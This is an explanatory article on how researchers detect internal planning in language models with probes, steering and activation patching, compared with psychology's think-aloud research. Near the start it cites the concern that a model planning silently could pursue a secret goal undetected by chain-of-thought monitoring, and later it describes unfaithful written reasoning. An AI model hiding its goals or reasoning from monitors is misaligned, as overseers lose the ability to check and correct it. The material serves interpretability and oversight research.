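# Detecting Internal Planning in AI Models with Process-Tracing Methods from Psychology

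## What would it mean for a language model to plan ahead?

A language model plans internally when it forms a representation of something it will write later and uses that representation to choose the words that come before. Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, produce text one small piece at a time, and their basic training consists of predicting the next piece from everything that precedes it. They can write rhyming verse, working programs and arguments that reach a conclusion, even though this process seems to involve no foresight. People who write such things usually have some idea of the ending before they reach it.

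It is hard to tell from a model's output whether it also plans ahead, but the answer has some practical importance. One way to watch a model for misbehaviour is to read the reasoning it writes before it acts. Hanna and Ameisen (2026) point out in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* that a model able to plan without writing anything down could work towards a secret goal without being detected this way.

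### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which can be words, parts of words, punctuation marks or line breaks. Given the text so far, the model computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and turns the scores into probabilities. The program running the model picks one token, appends it to the text and runs the model again, so writing a twenty-token sentence takes twenty runs.

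Nearly all current language models are transformers. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) described this network design in terms that most later work has adopted. At each token position, the model first converts the token into a list of numbers, which starts that position's residual stream. The residual stream is a running total that passes through a stack of layers (GPT-3, a model from 2020, has 96). Each layer reads the stream, computes something from it and adds the result back in. What a layer adds stays there unless a later layer removes it. After the last layer, the model converts the stream into scores for the next token. An activation is the list of numbers at one layer and one token position. It may have a few hundred entries in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one, which leaves room for far more than the identity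 of the current token. Elhage and colleagues believe that the stream often reserves space for information about other tokens.

A layer has two parts. Its MLP (short for multi-layer perceptron) works on each position separately. Its attention heads, of which there are several side by side, move information from one position to another. For the position it is working on, a head gives a weight to that position and to each earlier one, extracts something from each of their residual streams, and adds the weighted mixture to the current stream. If x_j is the residual stream at position j, and A_ij is the weight that position i gives to position j, the head adds to position i the quantity

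W_O · Σ_j A_ij · W_V · x_j

where W_V and W_O are matrices that the model learned in training. They determine what the head extracts and how it writes the result down. The weights A_ij determine where it looks, and the model computes them afresh for each text.

Attention lets each position in a text draw on earlier positions but not later ones. Whatever the model works out at one position therefore remains available to every position after it. If a model settled on a word at the end of one line of a poem, attention heads at each position in the next line could retrieve that word and let it influence the choice of token there, and none of this would appear in the text. We therefore can't infer how much a model has already worked out by the time a given token appears from the fact that it outputs one token at a time.

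### Reading an activation and changing it

The individual entries of an activation are hard to interpret because most of them respond to several unrelated things. Researchers therefore look for features, which are directions in activation space that stand for a recognisable concept, such as the word "rabbit" or the state of Texas. To find them, they train an auxiliary network that re-expresses each activation as a combination of a few items from a very large dictionary. A sparse autoencoder does this by rebuilding the activation it receives, while a transcoder takes the input of an MLP and predicts its output. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, used a dictionary of 30 million features to study Claude 3.5 Haiku, a lightweight commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. Researchers name a feature by looking at the texts that activate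 it most strongly and the output tokens it makes more likely, so the names are human interpretations. The dictionaries also have gaps. Lindsey and colleagues report that their method gave them a satisfying account of about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

One way to study an activation is to read it, usually with a probe, a small classifier that learns from many examples to recover a given piece of information. *Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) uses one of the simplest kinds, which multiplies the activation h by a matrix W, adds a constant b, and turns the result into probabilities over tokens. If the probe does well on examples it has not seen, the information is in the activation.

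Researchers can also change the activation and observe how the output changes. In steering, they add a chosen direction to the activation. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) computes this direction by averaging the activations from prompts that lead to one outcome and subtracting the average from prompts that lead to another. It then multiplies the difference by 1.5 and adds it at a single token position. Researchers can also suppress a feature by setting it to zero or to a negative value. Activation patching replaces the whole activation with the one from a run on a different input.

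Lindsey and colleagues give an example of what such interventions can establish. Claude 3.5 Haiku completes the prompt "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is" with "Austin", and features for Texas are active as it does so. When the researchers suppressed those features and activated features for California instead, the model answered "Sacramento". The model therefore uses its representation of Texas to produce "Austin". This is two-step reasoning, but both steps serve the next token, and planning has to concern later ones.

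Reading information from a model's activations can mislead on its own, because the model may never use that information. Ma and Rui explain that if attention at some position draws heavily on an informative word, that position will pick up the word's information whether or not later computation uses it from there. They therefore say that a position has a "planning-compatible representation" if a probe can decode the future word there much better than elsewhere, and call it a "causally active planning site" only if patching it redirects the output.

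Hanna and Ameisen tested the difference on a case that Dong and colleagues had counted as planning. They gave models the first sentence of a simple children's story and asked for one more sentence that introduced a new animal. A probe could predict which of four animals was coming from the activations at the last token of the prompt, with an F1 score (a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1) of 0.6 to 0.7 in Llama-3 8B and rather lower scores in most other models. Next they paired prompts that led to different animals and copied the last token's activations, at every layer, from one run into the other. If those activations held a working plan, the second story should have switched to the first story's animal. It did so in fewer than 10% of cases in every model, and mostly the animal did not change at all. Llama-3 switched more often than the others, and the model may also hold relevant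 information at other positions, so a plan remains possible, but the probe's success was poor evidence for one.

Later text can often be predicted from a model's activations because it is already predictable from the text so far. *Narrative Lookahead in LLMs* (Jung, Kim and colleagues, 2026) found that, in stories written by four open models, probes on the activations could predict the type of event at least four events ahead. Beyond the next event, however, the probes were not significantly better than predictors that used only the text.

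*Do language models plan ahead for future tokens?* (Wu, Morris and Levine, 2024) names two explanations for why a probe can predict later tokens from a model's features at the current position. In pre-caching, the model computes features that are useless at the current position but will be useful later. In the breadcrumbs account, the features that help with the current token also happen to help with later ones, so the probe can succeed even though the model did nothing to prepare for those tokens. In the paper's experiments, small models of the GPT-2 type, from 2019, showed little pre-caching, and larger models showed more. A later study of Google's Gemma 2, *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026), favored the breadcrumbs account. For predictions up to five tokens ahead, features that looked like pre-caching contributed less than features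 that served the current token.

### Reports, behaviour and internals

Activations are one of three kinds of evidence about what a model is doing, and the other two are easier to collect. Many models write out a chain of thought, which is reasoning that comes before the answer and that anyone can read. It is useful to the extent that it is faithful, meaning that it reflects the computation that produced the answer. Written reasoning may not be faithful even in simple cases. Lindsey and colleagues traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59. Some features computed a rough total near 92, others computed the last digit, 5, and together they produced 95. When the researchers asked the model how it had got the answer, it described adding the ones, carrying the 1 and adding the tens.

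Behaviour, the remaining source, has the opposite weakness. It is real, but we can infer little from it about its causes. *Before the Choice* (Sion, 2026) illustrates this with an agent that turns left at a junction. The agent may have compared both routes, repeated a response stored from earlier occasions, or followed a local rule, but an onlooker sees the same left turn in each case.

*Reasoning or Pattern Exploitation?* (2026) gives a small example in which all three kinds of evidence disagree. A language model had learned, through reinforcement learning, to play a game of Xs and Os on a three-by-three board. On one board it wrote out a conditional plan (if Player 2 goes here, Player 1 will have to block there) and then made the best possible move, but the same passage got the number of pieces and the contents of the rows wrong. On another board, which held one O and six empty squares,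 the model counted two Os and one empty square, and again made the best possible move. Someone who read only the plan, or looked only at the moves, would conclude that the model looks ahead. Yet a model that looked ahead from a mistaken view of the board would be unlikely to keep finding the right move. It seems more likely that the model was responding to patterns in the prompt, but finding out requires examining its internal computation.

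Psychologists have long had the same three-sided problem with people. They call methods that gather data on thinking while it happens "process tracing". *Process-tracing methods in decision making*, a survey by Schulte-Mecklenbeck and colleagues (2017), describes how research on decisions moved from simple algebraic theories of choice towards the mental processes behind it. The survey covers subjects' reports, movements, bodily signals, and brain recordings. These methods have loose but helpful parallels in language models. A chain of thought resembles a think-aloud protocol, the record of what people say while they work on a task, and psychologists have argued for decades over how far to trust such records. Activations take the place of brain recordings, with the large advantage that a researcher can do something impossible with a person: copy an activation exactly, overwrite it, and run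 the same sentence again with everything else unchanged.

### Planning and improvisation

Suppose a model has written "She looked at the dark sky and" and continues with "went back inside to fetch her umbrella". It could have produced this same sentence by improvising or by planning. If it improvised, it chose each token only when it reached it. Going back inside is a natural response to a dark sky, and fetching something is a natural reason to go. After "to fetch her", "umbrella" is the obvious next word because the model can still attend to the dark sky. No representation of the umbrella influenced the earlier words. If the model planned, a representation of "umbrella" was already active at the word "and", and the model wrote "went back inside to fetch her" because those words lead to "umbrella".

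Lindsey and colleagues had this contrast in mind when they examined how Claude 3.5 Haiku finishes a rhyming couplet about a carrot and a rabbit. They expected the model to improvise but found signs of a plan. Most later definitions are attempts to specify what in such a finding would count as planning.

Plans can also differ in where they are stored. Maar and colleagues call planning explicit if the model has written the plan out, as when a chain of thought opens with a list of steps, and implicit if the plan exists only in the activations. A model can have both kinds of plan at once, and the two can differ. Maar and colleagues mention experiments in which researchers nudged a model towards a wrong answer and the model then wrote out reasoning that justified it. The answer appears to follow from the written reasoning, but the model must have had some version of it before writing the reasoning.

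### Forward and backward planning

In ordinary use, as Hanna and Ameisen put it, planning means reasoning about which actions to take, and in which order, to reach a goal. For language models they translate this into two conditions. Given an input of n tokens, the model must have an internal representation of some token or concept t that does both of the following:

- **Forward planning:** it causes the model to output t at position n + k, where k is greater than 1. In other words, t is not simply the next token.
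- **Backward planning:** it causes the model to output a context that licenses t, that is, words that make t fit when it arrives.

One example of licensing is the English article. After "Someone who handles financial records is", a model that is going to write "accountant" has to write "an" first, because the choice between "a" and "an" depends on the next word.

Both conditions are about causes, and two small examples show why Hanna and Ameisen want them. In the first, a model outputs 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe on its activations at 6 could probably predict 8, 10, 12 and 14, for the same reason that any reader of the list could. But the model doesn't need to plan 14 in advance, because it can get each number from the previous one and the rule. Even if a probe could read "14" from something in the activations at 6, deleting that something should make no difference, because the model will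 have already written 12 when 14 is due and can apply the rule to it. So the case fails the forward condition, although it would pass a test based only on what a probe can read.

The sentence "The capital of Texas is Austin" comes closer to being an example of planning. At the token "Texas", a model may well already represent Austin, since the words so far call it up. Hanna and Ameisen suppose that removing this representation would stop the model from saying "Austin" two tokens later. If so, the forward condition holds. But the model can predict the intervening word, "is", without knowing the capital of Texas, so replacing the representation of Austin with one of Sacramento should leave "is" unchanged. The representation does not help bring the sentence to the point where "Austin" can be used. In the accountant sentence, by contrast, replacing "accountant" with "bookkeeper" should change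 "an" to "a".

The story animals example is much like the Austin one. In one model's continuation, "a small, curious fox" comes into a garage, a description that would fit almost any animal. Even if the patching had worked, Hanna and Ameisen would have hesitated to call this planning, because nothing before the word "fox" prepared for a fox in particular.

Maar and colleagues use the same two terms but set a causal standard only for successful planning. They define forward planning as creating, at an earlier position, a representation that encodes properties of later goal tokens, and backward planning as using that representation in generating the tokens in between. For planning to count as successful, the representation must help cause the goal tokens, and the tokens in between must make the goal tokens more likely.

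This definition is looser in two respects. First, a property is enough, so a model that has selected a rhyme sound but not a word counts as planning forward. Second, success is a separate matter, so a plan can fail. Hanna and Ameisen's forward condition excludes failed plans because it requires the representation to produce its token. Taken by itself, Maar and colleagues' forward planning would seem to include the counting model if its activations at 6 encode anything about 14. Whether that model counts as planning would then depend on the tests for success.

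Maar and colleagues test whether the words leading up to the goal make it more likely. They delete the last word of a generated line, hide the prompt that came before it, and let the model complete the fragment. In the umbrella sentence, this would mean giving the model "went back inside to fetch her" without the earlier mention of a dark sky. If the model supplied "umbrella" more often than it does after fragments from other contexts, the fragment would have made that word more likely. The effect would probably be modest, since people also go back inside for coats and phones.

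### A stricter test

In *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025) wanted criteria that a largely automatic procedure could apply to any text, however far apart the plan and goal are. Their test has two parts, and a single feature, active at a particular layer and position, must pass both.

The first part is future-token encoding. The researchers convert the feature's direction into token scores, the same way the model converts the residual stream at the top layer. A token that the model writes later must be among the highest-scoring ones.

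The second is precursor influence. They subtract a multiple of the feature's direction from the residual stream at the earlier position and let the model continue from there. Compared with the original text, the next token must change, at least one token between the next one and the future one must change, and the future token must disappear. In the umbrella sentence, suppressing an "umbrella" feature at "and" might yield "decided to stay at home", which would meet all three conditions. If the model still wrote "went back inside to fetch her" but ended with "coat", the feature would fail.

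Nainani and colleagues classify a feature as improvisation if it encodes the future token but has an effect only at the moment before that token appears. They label features that encode no future token "neither", though these may still matter a great deal, for instance by keeping the grammar or formatting correct. They use "can't say" when the future token already occurs in the prompt, because the model might just be attending to it there, and when suppressing the feature turns the output into nonsense, because the intervention may have broken the model instead of removing a plan.

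Applying this test everywhere would be impractical. Even Gemma-2-2B, a small model, has 26 layers with some 16,000 features each, so a text of 100 tokens has about 42 million combinations of feature and token position. The procedure starts with the next token and finds the 20,000 to 30,000 combinations that account for most of the model's prediction of it. It keeps those that encode a future token, groups the ones that point to the same token at the same position, about fifty per group, and suppresses each group as a whole. If a group passes the test, the procedure works backwards through the text to find the earliest point at which the plan was active.

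### What the definitions leave out

These strict criteria can miss a plan that doesn't affect the very next token. A model planning to write "umbrella" might well write "went" after "and" with or without that plan, so suppressing the umbrella feature would leave "went" in place. The procedure would then find no plan at that point and would have to detect it at a later word that does depend on it. The criteria also have a problem at short range. Nainani and colleagues say that their criteria work at any distance, but if the future token comes directly after the next one, no token lies between them that could change. Taken literally, the test excludes "an accountant", Hanna and Ameisen's standard case.

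The test also looks for single words. A model might settle on refusing a request, or on making an argument favour one side, long before it settled on any particular word, and no feature would then have the right token among its top scores. The test would also miss a plan that the model holds in several places, if the other copies still produced the same behaviour after one was suppressed. The class of undecidable cases is another problem, because many natural goals are already in the prompt. For example, someone who asks whether to take the train or the bus has supplied both possible answers. In a trial on 60 programming tasks that Gemma-2-2B had solved, the procedure reached a verdict of planning or improvisation for 24.

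The test could also find a plan where there is none. In the counting model, for example, a feature for even numbers in general might have 8, 10 and 12 all among its top tokens. Suppressing it at 6 could change the next number and the ones after it, and remove 12 altogether, which would formally count as a pass. Nainani and colleagues seem to have foreseen this kind of case, since they put a feature in the "can't say" class if its ranking ties several future tokens together. They also acknowledge that some features passed both parts of the test although only one of each feature's top ten tokens was related to the task.

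Hanna and Ameisen's conditions avoid some of these problems. They apply to concepts as well as tokens, and they place no specific requirement on the next token. But they exclude decisions that are settled early and need no preparation. Suppose a model settles on "guilty" before it begins to summarise a trial, then writes the same summary it would have written anyway. The early verdict causes the final word, but there is no backward planning, so their definition doesn't count it as a plan. That is reasonable if planning means working towards something, but the forward condition alone would be more useful for finding out when a model reached its decision.

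### One word ahead, or several steps

All of these definitions deal with one goal and the words that lead up to it, and none requires the model to have considered alternatives. A person can think "umbrella" and steer a sentence towards it without weighing any other word. A chess player who considers how an opponent might reply to each move, and what could follow that reply, is searching. Search involves several possible courses of action, some working out of where each one leads, and a choice that depends on the comparison.

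Drawing on research into how people think about the future, Sion distinguishes simulation, prediction, intention and planning, and warns against treating any representation of a possible future as proof of one of them. He then separates three claims about a model: that it contains information about a future state, that it carries out a computation that constructs or updates such information, and that the information guides its choice. Evidence for one claim is not evidence for the others. Holding a future word and writing towards it involves only the first and third, while search also requires the second.

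An animal study that Sion takes as his model gives the clearest picture of what search might look like from the inside. In 2007 Johnson and Redish recorded from the hippocampus, a brain region that tracks location, while rats stood at a difficult fork in a maze. The position decoded from these recordings moved ahead of the rat, sometimes down one arm and then down the other. Even in animals, though, foresight does not always require such a sweep. Some learning systems store predictions of where their actions tend to lead, and can use them to choose flexibly without going through each path at the time.

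In *Internal Planning in Language Models* (2025), Ustaomeroglu and colleagues ask how far ahead a model's computation reaches before it produces an output, and whether that computation tracks more than one branch. How far it reached depended on the task. In models they trained on strings from an artificial grammar, the computation before the first output token held information mainly about the next few tokens. In models that learned to find paths, it held a good deal of information about later tokens too. According to Sion, they also found traces of correct continuations that the model did not use.

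Such traces are suggestive, but they have more than one explanation. The model may have worked through the unused branch, or its activations may encode the map, and the probe may have learned to reconstruct the branch from that. Sion encountered a version of this problem in his experiments with small worlds described in text. A probe that can detect which option the model chose may identify the unchosen one by elimination. When he kept the choice and the candidates fixed and varied only which unchosen route continued, his probe was right 52.1% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. He does not conclude that the models represent no alternatives, since the probe may have failed to detect them.

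Maar and colleagues also cite an argument from Kambhampati and colleagues that a system that takes the same time over every token cannot do principled reasoning on its own. By this argument, a model that writes nothing down should be unable to search to any real depth. A transformer has a fixed number of layers, so it can take only a limited number of sequential steps before it must produce a token, whereas the number of branches in a search multiplies with each move. Writing out intermediate steps eases the limit, because each additional token allows another pass through the layers. Maar and colleagues accept that the argument applies to implicit planning, but reply that simpler, heuristic kinds of planning remain possible, much as people with limited planning ability still prepare their words before they speak. Planning a single word takes little computation, because an early position only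 has to represent the word and an attention head retrieve it later. A model could fail every puzzle that requires search and still write "an" because it had planned to write "accountant".

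## When can people's spoken accounts of their thinking be trusted?

The simplest way to find out whether someone planned something is to ask them. People answer readily, but psychologists have argued since the 1970s about how they arrive at their answers. Some hold that people mostly infer what they must have been thinking, much as an outside observer would. Others hold that people can report much of their thinking if they do so while they are thinking and aren't asked to explain it.

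### Plausible explanations

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people have little or no direct access to the mental processes behind their judgments and choices. When asked why they did something, people look for a plausible cause, using ideas about cause and effect that they share with those around them. If the real cause happens to be plausible, their answer will be right, but they will have inferred it, as an outsider could, rather than observed it in their own thinking.

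In one of their experiments, 81 students memorised pairs of words. The researchers had chosen some pairs to bring a particular answer to mind. For example, they expected "ocean–moon" to make students more likely to say "Tide" when asked to name a detergent. Across eight such pairs, the share of students who gave the target answer rose from 10% to 20%. Nearly all the students could still recall the pairs, yet they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it. When the researchers asked directly about the pairs, about a third of the students agreed that the pairs had probably affected their answers, but these reports did not match the pairs' real influence. For some target words nobody reported an effect, and for another, more than twice as many students reported one as the pair had probably influenced.

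In another experiment, 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They chose the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left. Nobody gave position as a reason, and when asked, virtually everyone denied that it had affected their choice.

These results have other possible explanations. The student who said he thought of Tide because his mother uses it may be right, and the word pair may only have added to that influence. Nisbett and Wilson accept that their participants may often have named a more important cause than the one under study, and that the shoppers may have denied the effect of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking study does not show that introspection is untrustworthy, because people who read it that way misunderstand what introspection is supposed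 to observe.

A better test compares people's explanations with the guesses of outsiders. Nisbett and Bellows asked women to read a long file on an applicant for a job as a crisis counsellor. The researchers independently varied five details: whether the file said the applicant was attractive, had an excellent academic record, had spilled coffee over the interviewer's desk, or had been in a serious car accident, and whether the reader expected to meet her. Each participant rated the applicant's likeability, sympathy, intelligence and flexibility, then said how much each detail had affected each rating. The researchers could work out the real effects by comparing participants who had seen a detail with those who had not. Observers who had not seen the file guessed how each detail would affect such ratings.

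For intelligence, the participants' reports were very accurate, with a correlation of .94 with the real effects, but the observers' guesses were just as accurate, at .98. For the other three ratings, both the participants' reports (−.31 for liking, .14 for sympathy and .11 for flexibility) and the observers' guesses were very inaccurate. The two groups agreed closely with each other on all four ratings, with correlations from .77 to .99. Nisbett and Wilson conclude that both groups drew on the same shared theories, and that a correct report shows awareness only if it is more accurate than an observer's guess.

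The correlations are less reliable than they look because each rests on only five pairs of averages, one for each detail. Averaging would also hide a participant who knew correctly that the spilled coffee had put her off when it had not bothered most of the others. Critics objected to the statistics, and a reanalysis of the data found evidence that participants had some access to their reasons. But the criterion is sound, and it applies equally well to language models. For example, Claude 3.5 Haiku claimed to have carried the 1, which is just what an observer would have guessed.

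### What people can report

In *Verbal Reports as Data*, Ericsson and Simon (1980) replied that critics had lumped together very different kinds of report. They proposed treating what people say as data, like response times or eye movements, which requires a theory of how people produce their reports.

Their theory starts from a standard model of memory. Short-term memory holds the few items, perhaps four, that a person has just been attending to. Long-term memory holds vastly more, but a person has to bring an item into short-term memory before reporting it. Someone multiplying 17 by 45 mentally holds a 7, a carried 3 and the intermediate product 315 in short-term memory at various moments, and can say each aloud. Adding 3 and 4 leaves no intermediate steps to report, because the person retrieves 7 directly from long-term memory.

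What happens next depends on how much work it takes to turn the contents of short-term memory into speech. Ericsson and Simon distinguish three levels:

- At Level 1, the thought is already in words and the person just says them. This should neither change the thinking nor slow it down.
- At Level 2, the thought is in some other form, such as an image, and the person has to put it into words. This may slow the thinking, but should leave its course largely the same.
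- At Level 3, the person has to select, infer or explain something, for instance by giving a reason for every move in a puzzle. This can require information that they would not otherwise have attended to, so it may change what they think next.

When done properly, thinking aloud stays within the first two levels. The instructions ask people to say what they are thinking, but not to justify it.

People's accounts are also more reliable right after a short task, when some of what they attended to is still in short-term memory. Later they have to retrieve it from long-term memory, which loses details and sometimes supplies a memory of a different occasion. The least reliable reports come from general questions at the end of a long session, such as "How did you do these tasks?", because people can answer from their knowledge of how one ought to do such tasks. People can also say yes to a leading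 question, such as "Did you use X as a subgoal?", without remembering anything. If they mention aiming for X unprompted, that is better evidence that they had that aim, because the remark is much harder to explain otherwise.

Even a good protocol will have gaps, and the theory predicts where. Recognising a face, recalling a familiar fact and moving a hand leave only their results in short-term memory. Practice has the same effect on other skills, which Ericsson and Simon compare to compiling a computer program. The compiled program runs about ten times faster but no longer exposes its intermediate steps, so an expert may have less to report than a beginner. People also tend to fall silent during very demanding tasks. A thought that leads immediately to an action can disappear before they mention it, as the psychologist Adriaan de Groot observed when chess grandmasters considered their moves.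 A protocol that contains no plan is therefore weak evidence that the person had none. Thinking aloud is probably especially bad at showing how far ahead people plan their sentences, since fluent speakers choose most of their words too quickly to report on the choice.

This theory accounts for much of Nisbett and Wilson's evidence. The shoppers had presumably never attended to the position of the stockings, so they had no memory of its influence and had to infer a reason when asked to explain their choice. Ericsson and Simon also reinterpret a 1931 experiment in which Norman Maier asked people to tie together two cords that hung from a ceiling, too far apart to hold at once. When people were stuck, Maier casually set one cord swinging. They typically solved the problem within 45 seconds by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Fewer than a third reported the hint, even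 after persistent questioning. Ericsson and Simon point out that the people who left it out were those who said the solution had come in a single step.

Another of Maier's findings fits Nisbett and Wilson's view better. Some people also saw him twirl a weight on a cord, which he had found did not help. All of them said the twirling had helped and denied that the swinging cord had played any part. They seem to have filled the gap in their memory with a plausible cause.

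The two sides agree on more than the titles of their papers suggest. Ericsson and Simon accept that people often cannot report the causes of their behaviour, and that Nisbett and Wilson's participants were no better than observers at identifying those causes. Nisbett and Wilson accept that people know what they are attending to, what they feel and what they intend, and can often describe the intermediate results of their thinking. They also say that their studies do not rule out accurate reports from people who are interrupted mid-thought or coached to pay attention to their thinking.

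Nisbett and Wilson still differ from Ericsson and Simon over what a series of intermediate results can reveal. One of Maier's participants, a psychology professor, said that he had pictured monkeys swinging from trees. Nisbett and Wilson believe him, but deny that the picture was the process by which he solved the problem. Ericsson and Simon's approach doesn't require it to be. It makes a modest use of the report, the easiest kind to defend, by treating the remark as data that a model of his thinking should be able to account for, whether or not he understood the picture's role.

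### Does speaking change the thinking?

A spoken account can be accurate and still mislead if speaking changes what the person thinks, an effect psychologists call reactivity. It is a particular problem for research on planning, because having to give reasons seems to make people plan more. In a 1962 study by Gagné and Smith, people solved the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle that involves moving a stack of discs between pegs. Those who had to state a reason for every move found shorter solutions and did better on a harder version afterwards. A follow-up study found the same benefit when people gave the reasons silently to themselves, so the benefit seems to have come from the extra thought rather than the speech.

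Merely thinking aloud may have the opposite effect. Ericsson compared people who thought aloud while solving sliding-tile puzzles with people who worked in silence. The silent group needed fewer moves on the first few puzzles, which suggests that they were planning further ahead. But they also worked alone and typed their moves into a computer, while the others told an experimenter which tiles to move, so Ericsson and Simon could not say what caused the difference.

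Russo, Johnson and Stephens (1989) ran a more careful test in *The validity of verbal protocols*. Twenty-four students each worked on four kinds of problem. They thought aloud on one kind, worked silently on another, and reported their thoughts after each problem on the other two. The researchers chose tasks for which Ericsson and Simon's theory made different predictions.

| Task | Prediction from the theory | Accuracy when thinking aloud | Average time, silent and aloud |
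|---|---|---|---|
| Adding three three-digit numbers mentally | At risk, because of the load on memory | Down 14 percentage points | 14.8 and 15.9 seconds |
| Solving five-letter anagrams | No change | No significant change | 14.2 and 20.4 seconds |
| Choosing the better of two gambles | No change | Up 20 percentage points | 33.8 and 41.2 seconds |
| Completing a pattern of figures (Raven's matrices) | At risk, because people must put pictures into words | No significant change | 35.8 and 38.4 seconds |

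The increase in time was statistically significant only for anagrams and gambles. The fall in accuracy on addition is not a serious problem for the theory, because Ericsson and Simon had warned by 1984 that speaking could disrupt tasks that put a heavy load on short-term memory. The result for gambles is harder to explain. Participants had to choose, for instance, between a .32 chance of $6.90, worth about $2.21 on average, and a .54 chance of $4.30, worth about $2.32. Russo and colleagues suggest that people who work silently take shortcuts to avoid this tedious arithmetic, and that people with an experimenter listening are more inclined to do it properly. They call this explanation speculative. They also could not rule out an effect of the initial training session, in which every student had practised a method that asked for explanations.

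The same experiment shows that later reports can be unreliable. When students saw only their answer while recalling their thoughts, they made fewer statements per problem than when thinking aloud (4.6 instead of 17.7 for the patterns, and 7.6 instead of 10.1 for addition). When they could see the addition problem again, they made 13.3 statements, more than they had made while solving it. Russo and colleagues suspect that students reconstructed steps from the problem instead of remembering them. But some of those may have been real steps that students had been too busy to mention the first time, and the experiment cannot distinguish between these explanations.

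The largest body of evidence, a 2011 meta-analysis of 94 studies by Fox, Ericsson and Best, favours Ericsson and Simon. According to the review *Reactivity to Measures of Metacognition*, the meta-analysis found no reactivity on average when people simply voiced their thoughts. When the instructions asked for more, such as explanations, people performed better than they did in silence. The effect of thinking aloud may also depend on the task, according to the review. This is compatible with an average near zero. In Russo and colleagues' experiment, for example, a gain on gambles and a loss on addition would have largely cancelled out.

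Thinking aloud can also change how people think without changing their performance. Russo and colleagues mention a study by Biehal and Chakravarti in which people who thought aloud chose the same products as people who worked silently. A later protocol suggested that those who thought aloud had organised their choice more around the products' attributes and less around brands.

The educational researcher Peter Smagorinsky raised a more basic objection in 1998. He worked in the tradition of the Soviet psychologist Lev Vygotsky, which treats speech as a tool that shapes thought. On this view, putting a thought into words develops it, so any method of thinking aloud would change the thoughts being reported. Ericsson and Simon (1998), in *How to Study Thinking in Everyday Life*, answered that Vygotsky himself had distinguished inner speech, which is fragmentary, from speech addressed to other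 people. They argued that proper think-aloud protocols resemble inner speech. A person multiplying 24 by 36 says things like "carry the 2" and "one forty four", and makes little effort to be understood. They said Smagorinsky's examples contained descriptions and explanations for a listener, which is Level 3 speech and should change the thinking.

This is a fair answer to the examples, but it risks being circular. If researchers classify speech as Level 3 whenever it turns out to affect performance, no result could count against the theory. They have to assign the level based on the task and the instructions, before they see the results. The gambles task remains an awkward case by that standard. Russo and colleagues recommended adding a silent control group to check whether speaking affects performance. They did not recommend giving up protocols, which they thought offered more insight into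 mental processes than any other method.

### Analysing protocols with language models

Think-aloud protocols became less common in cognitive science partly because they take so long to analyse. In *Scaling up the think-aloud method*, Wurgaft, Prystawski and colleagues (2025) used language models to automate most of the analysis. They asked 640 people to think aloud while playing the Game of 24, in which players use ordinary arithmetic to make 24 from four numbers. Software transcribed the recordings, and a language model then turned each transcript into a search graph, a diagram of the sets of numbers the player considered and the operations connecting them.

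Two of the researchers coded 50 transcripts by hand, which took each of them over eight hours on average. At that rate, all 4,947 usable transcripts would have taken 816 hours. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from 2024, coded the full set in under two hours for $74. It agreed with the human coders somewhat less than they agreed with each other. The individual graphs therefore warrant some caution, but they are good enough to show general patterns.

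Some of these patterns concern planning, such as working backwards from the goal of 24 by setting a subgoal. A player who has 2, 3, 4 and 9 might say "six fours are 24, so can I make 6?" and then find (3 + 9) ÷ 2. Players set such subgoals aloud in only 9% of trials, but they solved 65% of the problems when they set exactly one, compared with 53% when they set none. The difference was weaker or not significant when other, more error-prone language models did the coding. Players may also have set subgoals without mentioning them. The researchers discarded 1,240 of the original 6,400 trials because the recordings contained nothing relevant to the task, even though an automatic detector had been reminding quiet players to speak.

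Wurgaft and colleagues also gave the same problems to a control group of 60 people who worked silently. The silent group found the answer 53% of the time and those who thought aloud 49%, a difference that fell just short of statistical significance. Thinking aloud slowed people down, from 117.7 seconds per problem to 125.1. The same problems were hard for both groups, which suggests that both approached them in much the same way.

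Protocols can also help researchers choose between theories that behaviour alone cannot separate. Xie, Jagadish and colleagues (2026), in *Think-Aloud Reshapes Automated Cognitive Model Discovery Beyond Behavior*, had a language model write small programs to predict how each of 72 people would choose between risky options. In one condition they gave the model only the person's choices, and in the other they also gave it what the person had said while choosing. The programs written with the protocols predicted choices on new trials better on average, but they were better for only 59.7% of the participants.

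For 69.4% of participants, the best program in the second condition also worked in a different way. Many programs that compared the two options directly were replaced by ones that first combined the gains, losses and probabilities within each option. Xie and colleagues infer that the protocols revealed mechanisms that the choices alone did not. They may be right, but they do not report how often the type of program changes when the search is repeated on the same choices, so part of the shift could be due to chance. The better predictions are stronger evidence that the protocols contained information about how people decided.

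### How a chain of thought differs from a protocol

Ericsson and Simon's reasons for trusting people who think aloud do not easily apply to a model's chain of thought. In their theory, people speak from short-term memory, which holds the few items they are using to think. A transformer has no obvious equivalent of this store, and the token it writes at a given position need not reflect the part of the activation that will most affect the answer.

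A chain of thought also plays a different role in thinking than speech does. A person who multiplies 17 by 45 aloud could do the same calculation silently, so speech is largely a by-product. A model that writes "315" for 7 × 45 can use that result in the rest of the calculation, much as a person does when working on paper. Psychologists try to avoid reactivity, in which reporting thoughts changes the thinking, but for a model this effect is the main benefit of writing. A model answering without a chain of thought is therefore not a silent control group in Russo and colleagues' sense, because removing the chain of thought removes the intermediate steps as well as the report.

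In one respect this makes written reasoning more trustworthy than speech. If the model gets the 315 it needs from the text, the text shows a real step in the calculation. But a model can also write steps that its answer does not depend on, and these look the same as the real ones. Researchers therefore have to measure faithfulness in other ways, such as altering the reasoning and seeing whether the answer changes.

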